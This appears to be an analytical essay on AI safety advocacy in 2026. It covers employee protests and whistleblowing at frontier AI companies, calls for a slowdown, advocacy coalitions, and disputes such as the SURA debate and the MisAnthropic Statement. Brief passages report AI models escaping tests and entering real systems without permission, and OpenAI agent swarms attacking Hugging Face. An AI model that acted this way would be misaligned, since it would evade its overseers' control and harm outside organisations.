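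A voluntary slowdown carries legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Chemical companies had similar worries about jointly punishing the worst companies in their group. A law that required every company to slow down would largely remove this risk, because the companies would be obeying a government instead of making a deal among themselves.

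## Employees who refuse, resign or speak out

The groups suing in San Francisco may need years of litigation to see a frontier AI company's internal documents. The company's employees work with those documents every day, so they are better placed than outside advocates to notice a broken promise. They can also hurt the company by stopping work, because it depends on their labour.

### When refusing to work is a penalty

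Employees who report a breach raise p, the chance of detection in the condition g ≤ pL, and employees who stop work raise L, the company's loss. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from a surveillance contract, and replacing an engineer costs it $500,000 in recruitment and lost time. If 20 engineers resign in protest, the company loses $10 million and keeps the contract. If 150 threaten to resign, replacing them would cost $75 million, so the company does better to drop the contract before they leave. The cost per engineer would probably also rise, because few places have 150 specialists available to hire.

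Refusals and resignations therefore hurt a company badly only if the employees' skills are scarce, many of them act together, and the company cannot readily replace them with new recruits, contractors or machines. Employees also have to act without knowing how many colleagues will follow, and the first to resign may lose a salary and unvested shares without changing anything. Even if they stop their own employer, a rival may still take the contract.

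### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and to promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the workforce, eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

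That June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The protesters had changed the company's conduct within about three months, without help from a court or legislature.

Google gave up little money by leaving Project Maven. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million at first, and even the $250 million a year mentioned as a possibility in leaked emails would have been about 0.2% of its parent company's revenue. Losing a few hundred machine learning specialists could have cost it far more. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2025 it raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

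Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development at a time of global competition. By then the company had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. The pledge had depended on executives' fear of losing employees, and nobody outside the company could enforce it once that fear had faded.

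### The OpenAI staff revolt

OpenAI's employees made the same threat much more forcefully in November 2023. The board had dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.

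By the night of 21 November, Altman had an agreement to return and most of the board was leaving. All the conditions for an effective penalty were present. The employees had rare skills, nine in ten acted together, the board could not have rebuilt the company without them, and Microsoft's offer meant they risked very little by signing.

The campaign for Sam Altman's return is strong evidence that employees can overrule the people legally in charge of a frontier AI company, but it doesn't show that they would do so for the sake of safety, because they weren't campaigning for restraint. OpenAI's board was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Employees also had a financial interest in his return, because the company had been about to let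 them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many may simply have thought that the board had acted badly and failed to explain its decision.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

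The most concrete change had come a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI dropped its threat to take back vested shares from departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to disparage it. The company also released most former employees from the agreements. It did so after the news site Vox reported the practice in May. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had helped to expose the practice by refusing to sign. He was willing to lose shares worth about $1.7 million to keep his freedom to speak.

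The 13 signers didn't threaten to withhold any work, and most had already left. Their letter added to the pressure for legal protection for whistleblowers, which California included in SB 53 the next year, but a previous state bill already contained similar protection when the letter appeared. Press exposure and embarrassment over the contracts probably did more than the letter to change OpenAI's conduct.

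### One resignation and 115 million views

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he urged researchers elsewhere to reconsider working for the companies. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

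Coxon, who had worked at both leading companies, told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Coxon's post had over 115 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. Colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

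Lichtenberg suggests two explanations for the difference in reach. Most Americans had turned against data centres since February, so they were more willing to believe the worst about the industry. The post may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right. This kind of spread also means that the next person to resign can't count on a similar audience.

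The summer's security incidents probably helped too. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission.

### The chief executives call for a slowdown

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz said the risk was "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The following weekend, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly.

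Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei noted that some of the coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, and said that pacing progress did not mean halting it.

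Amodei gave reasons other than Coxon's resignation: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had also endorsed the idea before Coxon resigned. In late July, he and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division were among 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

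The July statement had far more signatures than the Right to Warn letter, and many of its signers would have been hard to replace, but they did not threaten to stop work. One of them, OpenAI's Leo Gao, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A strike by all 1,171 might have slowed several companies at once, which the signers said no company could do alone. But they were asking for tools to make a slowdown possible later, and many may not have wanted one yet. The statement also put little pressure on any company whose chief executive signed it.

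The industry was also divided. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes Sam Altman as supporting pacing and Mark Zuckerberg as opposing a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

### What followed the calls

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Zuckerberg could sign it despite opposing a slowdown because the promises concerned how companies check their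 work, not how fast they develop AI.

Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee the next day that the companies hadn't "meaningfully paced the frontier yet". In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development. He argues that if they were really slowing down, progress towards automating that research would slow too. This is a better test than counting promises, but outsiders would need data from the companies to apply it.

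Some stronger action came later, including OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House set up a task force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. By early December Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

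None of the bills had passed. Coxon's resignation clearly drew attention and may have hastened the promises. Its effect on the later measures is harder to establish, because the security incidents, state lawsuits and an election also created pressure for them.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October. A week later, OpenAI publicly defended them, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

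The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

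Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, because someone may break a confidentiality policy for the sake of safety. Whoever is right, cautious employees may avoid telling an evaluator anything a manager has not approved unless they know exactly what the three did wrong. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

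Outside evaluators, if admitted as promised, will depend on employees to tell them where to look. Kokotajlo testified that there had been several rogue swarms at OpenAI, but that the company let METR investigate only one and gave it six days on the premises.

Another member of OpenAI's safety team, David Robinson, resigned at about the same time and published an essay explaining why. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes his view that frontier companies need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, so that one human mistake doesn't lead to disaster. AI safety groups disagree about whether people who share his concerns should leave or stay.

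### What whistleblower law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. The Right to Warn letter called these laws inadequate because many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated. An employee who reported that a company was building something legal but extremely dangerous might have had no protection.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap in California. It protects employees who reasonably believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and if they show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

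But this protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. Other laws may help in a particular case, but an employee thinking of speaking to an evaluator would need a lawyer to find out.

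Legal protection can make it safer for employees to report problems without making it safer to refuse work. SB 53 doesn't give employees the right to keep their jobs if they decline to train a model.

### When AI does more of the research

Employees' power also depends on how much the company still needs them. Kokotajlo says that AI now writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates about a 50% chance that it will be able to do the whole research process by the end of 2028.

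Suppose 200 researchers do all their own programming and 50 resign. The company loses a quarter of its output until it can hire replacements. Now suppose that each of the 200 supervises 12 AI agents that do the programming. After the same 50 resign, the company still has its computers, and the other 150 researchers can keep every agent running by supervising 16 each. They may supervise less carefully, so the resignations could make the work more dangerous while hardly slowing it down.

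For a while, automation could instead give some employees more leverage. If AI does everything except choose the experiments and judge the results, the few people who can do those things become more valuable, and ten of them might be able to delay work that once needed hundreds of people. Competition for such people has been intense. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers pay packages that news reports put at over $100 million. But this leverage would last only until AI could make those judgements too, and a company can more easily keep a small group happy with money.

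Automation could also reduce what employees know about the work. Kokotajlo quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Someone who relies on a model's explanation of its own work may not notice a problem worth reporting. If this continues, employees will become less able to detect a breach as well as less able to punish one. Those who think they may need to refuse therefore have a reason to organise while their absence would still stop the work.

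### Refusals that nobody reports

These cases are a poor sample of what employees do. Reporters write about mass letters and resignations, but rarely hear about an engineer who turns down a job offer, asks for a transfer or talks a manager out of a project. They also miss many protests that fail. Employees look less influential than they are when these private actions go unreported and more influential when failed protests do, and nobody knows which error is larger.

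Quiet refusals can work. In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company compete for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. The public found out only because Bloomberg reported it that June, when Maven had made such disputes newsworthy.

Employees who keep their reasons for refusing secret, however, make it harder for others to follow them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he did not publish a full account of his reasons until 1985. Colleagues who might have shared his doubts therefore had no example to follow, and the laboratory carried on without him.

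## How AI safety coalitions grow and split

Even a famous refusal mainly attracts people who already work on AI, so many advocacy groups have looked for allies outside the industry. By the end of 2026 they were working with trade unions, churches, conservative family organisations and YouTube creators, some with millions of members or subscribers. Those numbers matter to a politician or company only if those people will vote, spend money or stop work over AI.

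### Unions, churches and YouTube channels

More than 40 organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation. Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, have both endorsed it.

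The unions are the only endorsers that can call a strike. SAG-AFTRA, which represents American film and television actors, struck for 118 days in 2023 against the studios that employ its members, and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. But American labour law largely prevents unions from striking to pressure other companies, and few employees of frontier AI companies belong to a union. Unions can therefore put strong pressure on employers over how they use AI, but have almost no such power over whether OpenAI trains a larger model.

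Unions and churches may be able to deliver votes. The teachers' federation alone has about 1.8 million members and plenty of experience getting them to the polls. But its members also care about pay, pensions and class sizes, and an endorsement from their leaders doesn't show how many would change their vote over AI. Nor does a declaration signed by church leaders show how many of their congregants would.

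The contacts an alliance creates may be worth more than the endorsements. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, three of the four non-profits that sued frontier AI companies in November, have all endorsed the declaration, though they may have known one another anyway.

The Alliance for a Better Future recruits only on the right. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* lists the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among its members. The alliance wants "common-sense" guardrails on AI development and opposes technology companies' efforts to remove state protections. It planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026. It can get a hearing from Republicans who would distrust an organisation with Democratic roots. But the four Republican Senate candidates it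 backed in November all lost.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition has over 50 member organisations on four continents. Its founders include Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and its work includes coordinating policy, designing AI systems and helping countries other than the United States and China act together. Many of its members are research institutes, foundations and policy groups such as the Atlantic Council. They have money and expertise, but few have a mass membership to mobilise.

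Team Human has the largest audience and the most specific request. The campaign is run by online creators whose channels have more than 300 million subscribers combined, and its two-sentence statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the campaign would collect 300,000 signatures, or about 690 for each of the 435 U.S. House districts even if all the signers were American. Some would be too young to vote, since several of the channels are popular with children.

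| | Main participants | What it asks for | What they could deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Unions, religious and family groups, AI safety groups | Humans in charge of AI | Some members' votes, and strikes against their own employers |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Conservative and child-safety groups | Guardrails on AI, and no loss of state protections | At least $10 million in 2026, and access to Republicans |
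| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Research, policy and philanthropic organisations | Safe, democratised and fair AI | Money, expertise and contacts abroad |
| Team Human | Online creators | A global slowdown by international agreement | Attention and signatures |

### Why broad alliances block better than they build

Team Human's creators signed the same statement for different reasons. One mentioned the AI agents that had hacked a real company in July, another the environment, and a third misinformation. These differences do no harm in a petition, but a coalition that wants a particular law has to decide which problem the law should address first, and the more partners it has, the less they are likely to agree on.

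Suppose a union wants employers to negotiate before replacing workers with AI, a church group wants to keep chatbots from acting as companions to children, and a safety group wants a limit on the power of new models. All three would oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, because each hopes a state will pass the law it wants. But a bill with all three demands would be opposed by the opponents of each, and if the groups had to choose one demand, two of them would get nothing.

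In *The Flood*, Leicht applies much the same reasoning to the alliance that defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. He calls it "almost impossibly broad", good at mobilising against light regulation but hard to use for anything else. He thinks most of its members, including child-safety groups and unions, would never give up state laws in return for federal rules that covered only the most powerful models.

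The case for such alliances is still strong. A major AI bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party has. Leicht sets out the argument that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and can't build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. In the message experiments, people were much more willing to act over jobs or the environment than over extinction, so a group that worries mainly about extinction may make no progress without partners who talk about other issues.

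A safety group that joins a coalition risks getting its partners' policy and not its own. A law that kept chatbots away from children could be excellent and still leave a company free to train a model that nobody can control. The partners worry that the safety group might abandon them once the government offers it the rules it wanted.

### The federal draft that safety groups rejected

The groups faced that choice in 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

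Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First election network, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings, with one showing a candlelight vigil for dead children.

The groups could have had good reasons for refusing. Suppose a safety group values the existing state laws at 30 points, the draft at 60 and the stronger federal law it hopes to get later at 90. If it rejects the draft, it keeps the 30 and has some chance, q, of reaching 90. Waiting is then worth

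30 + 60q,

which is more than 60 only if q is above one half. If dangerous systems might arrive before the stronger law does, q has to be higher still.

For a child-safety group, the same draft might replace state laws worth 40 points with federal rules worth 10. That group should reject it even if nothing better ever comes along. A safety group that thinks q is only 30% would gain by accepting, but it would be supporting a 30-point loss for an ally it may need in the next fight. It could reasonably refuse for the sake of the alliance, and outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether it disliked the draft or was honoring a commitment to its allies.

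Leicht thinks the groups rejected the draft both because they believed time was on their side and because they had committed themselves to the alliance. So far, waiting looks reasonable, since the Democrats have won Congress and the SAFE AI Act would go further than the draft. But Congress hasn't passed the act or any alternative, so the groups still don't have anything to replace the offer they turned down.

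Leicht liked the draft and was inferring his opponents' reasoning from the outside. He concedes that the draft would probably have failed whatever his opponents did. He worries more that the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the groups on privacy or copyright may now expect an attack ad for proposing a compromise. This is plausible, but he names no legislator whom the campaign against Trahan deterred.

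### A global pause or safer companies

The groups that rejected the draft at least agreed that governments should regulate AI companies. Advocates are more deeply divided over whether to help the companies they consider safest. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started a long argument about this with his essay *Against SURA*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, SURA's supporters think that a company that takes the dangers seriously must stop building advanced AI even if its rivals carry on. They also think that its employees, including those who work on safety, should resign, and that a country should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

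Alexander also wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail. In his fallback, Plan C, the companies that care most about safety get as far ahead as they can. They then pause together and use their lead to make one very powerful system safe before other companies catch up. If those companies had already stopped, the fallback would depend on people who care less about safety.

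Some invented numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and humanity survives 90% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one. The overall chance of survival is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54%.

If unilateral stopping doubled the chance of a global pause to 20%, but cut the chance of surviving without one to 40%, the total chance of survival would fall to 50%, and Alexander would be right to oppose it. But someone else might think that the chance of surviving without a pause is only 10%, and that unilateral stopping would cut it to 5%. On those figures, the total rises from 18% to 22%, so stopping is better. Both agree that a global pause would be best, but they could still spend years campaigning against each other.

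Mowshowitz accepts that much of the hope lies in the fallback, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that the two plans compete as much as Alexander thinks. A researcher who resigns and explains why may make a pause more likely while doing little damage to Plan C, or even helping it.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objects that Alexander picked the weakest version of his opponents' idea. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped research on more capable models and moves the staff to safety research and products. If no other company follows, it resumes the research. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do. To keep such a promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies rarely do.

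Plan C depends on the safest company having a lead it can give up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects it to end up less than a month ahead. If CA23 is right, Plan C is a much weaker fallback than Alexander supposes, whether or not it is ethical.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, does object to the ethics of Plan C. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens. He argues that Plan C is much the same as cruder calls for American dominance, because in both a small group decides that it is good and must therefore get the dangerous technology first. Other groups can believe the same of themselves just as sincerely. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking.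 On this view, Plan C also makes it harder to recruit anyone outside the favoured companies, because everyone else would have to trust those companies.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply at length. Alexander compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, and says he wouldn't ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace instead imagines a government that discovers drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A militia is also arming, and plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too.

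The analogies differ in whether anyone has the power to stop both sides. The government in Pace's analogy can arrest both groups, whereas nobody can order both armies in Ukraine to stop, so if one gives up, the other wins. Alexander's argument is strongest if no state can or will stop all the companies, and much weaker if one might. The campaign for a pause is trying to get governments to stop them, so part of the disagreement is about whether the campaign can succeed.

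### PauseAI and Stop AI

Campaigners who agree on stopping AI companies can still split over methods. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to campaign for an international pause. It lobbies politicians and holds peaceful, legal protests. In February 2024 its American members protested outside OpenAI's offices with a smaller group, No AGI. One of No AGI's leaders later helped found Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and is willing to break the law to get it.

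Stop AI members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them. They planned to argue in court that the danger of extinction justified the blockade. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office tried to hand Sam Altman a subpoena in the case while he was speaking onstage in San Francisco. The case drew more news coverage than most of PauseAI's lawful protests had.

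Later that month Stop AI announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It said it feared he might get a weapon, and that it had warned the police and AI companies. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside its offices. The group repeated its commitment to non-violence, but for a few days news coverage of AI protesters focused on a possible attack on the people they were protesting against.

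In experiments, a radical group made a moderate one look better, but participants could easily tell the two apart. Newspaper readers have little more than the names PauseAI and Stop AI to distinguish the groups, so PauseAI may get some of the blame for Stop AI's conduct without looking better by comparison.

PauseAI also has more allies to lose. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside teachers and church leaders, many of whom would not want to be associated with a group whose members get arrested. Stop AI has few such partners. Stop AI's members could reply that PauseAI had by then protested lawfully for over two years and no company had paused. OpenAI later paused training, but the two groups' protests probably had little to do with it.

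### The MisAnthropic Statement

PauseAI's founder and the heads of its global and American organisations later joined a stranger alliance when they signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and ask readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

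The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about extinction for years, signed along with Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The chairman of the conservative Alliance for a Better Future also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin (*‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026) that people in this coalition "disagree on almost everything". The coalition could be so broad because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. Soares and Verdon could not have written a joint statement about how fast anyone should develop AI.

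Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting the same work to investors as an advantage, of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

Nobody disputes that Anthropic dropped the commitments, and Amodei answers that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic had already had to defend its lobbying in October, after someone leaked a federal safety bill it had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replies that a company tells Congress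 what it would accept when it circulates a bill, and he found the terms unacceptable.

The remaining charge is harder to settle. Anthropic can consistently believe both that self-improving AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should build it before someone worse does. This is Plan C again, and whether it looks like hypocrisy depends on whether the reader accepts Alexander's argument. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model. The critics may have influenced him, but he had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

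The statement had no visible effect on investors, who lost nothing by ignoring it. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever. The statement did draw attention, and by 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories. It may also make Anthropic's next claim about safety harder to believe.

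### Who pays the critics

Hendrycks has also claimed that some groups privately agreed with the criticism of Anthropic but feared for their relationships or funding. He organised the statement and has not named the groups, and nobody else can check his claim. Some groups might have thought the statement unfair or a waste of effort and given him a polite excuse. But groups that were afraid would be unlikely to say so in public, so their silence isn't evidence against his claim.

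Even one organisation's accounts of its role in a coalition can vary a lot. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center "joined a rare coalition" to sign the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the center's newsletter that it had led the effort. Both accounts may be literally true, but someone who read only the first would think the coalition had formed by itself.

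Enough money is involved to make fear of offending donors plausible. Anthropic is one of Public First's large donors. Two early Anthropic investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have been among the biggest donors to AI safety work. Many Anthropic employees also care about AI safety and are now rich. At the price of the share offering, one ten-thousandth of the company was worth $150 million. A small advocacy group could offend a future donor without knowing who that donor was.

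Financial ties don't always keep advocacy groups silent. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, yet its chair, president and head of government affairs all signed the statement. A cryptocurrency donation from Buterin in 2021, which the institute valued at about $665 million, may have given it the financial independence to do so. Some signatories also had ties to xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks has advised it for a token salary.

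A researcher could test Hendrycks's claim by checking whether groups funded by Anthropic, its investors or its staff signed less often than similar groups without that funding. But a lower rate would not prove that the funded groups were afraid, because donors tend to choose groups that already agree with them. Private messages sent before the statement appeared would be better evidence.

### When disagreement is useful

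Leicht, writing before the share offering, thought the movement had too little variety to make good use of the money that AI employees were about to receive. He expected a few organisations with similar tactics to take most of it, and thought opponents could easily identify and attack them. He preferred many groups that suited different politicians. A Republican who worries about China could work with one, and a left-wing populist who distrusts the AI companies could work with another that takes no money from them. He also expected the donors to disagree, since some wanted to nationalise the companies and others wanted them to release models in public and learn from the results.

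His argument is about spreading risk. Suppose that one united campaign has a 20% chance of getting an effective law passed. Five independent campaigns with a 10% chance each would do better, because the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

But the campaigns may reduce one another's chances. If attacks from their own side cut each campaign's chance to 4%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 18%, slightly lower than if they had united. The campaigns also need to be independent. Five groups that all depend on Anthropic's employees for money might fail together if the company's shares collapsed or voters turned against its donations.

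Nobody knows which policy would work best, so disagreement can also help advocates improve their views. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged drafts privately and revised them until neither wanted further changes. They report that they persuaded each other on many points and ended up much closer to agreement. This is easy for two writers who don't answer to members, donors or allies. It would be harder for Americans for Responsible Innovation to change its position on the federal draft after paying for advertisements against it.

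Groups can lobby, protest and sue separately without harming one another much, and a politician who won't meet PauseAI may still meet the Heritage Foundation. Their divisions are more likely to hurt them when Congress is considering a single large AI bill, which could happen in 2027. A senator who doesn't want to regulate AI could vote against that bill and quote the safety groups that called it too weak.
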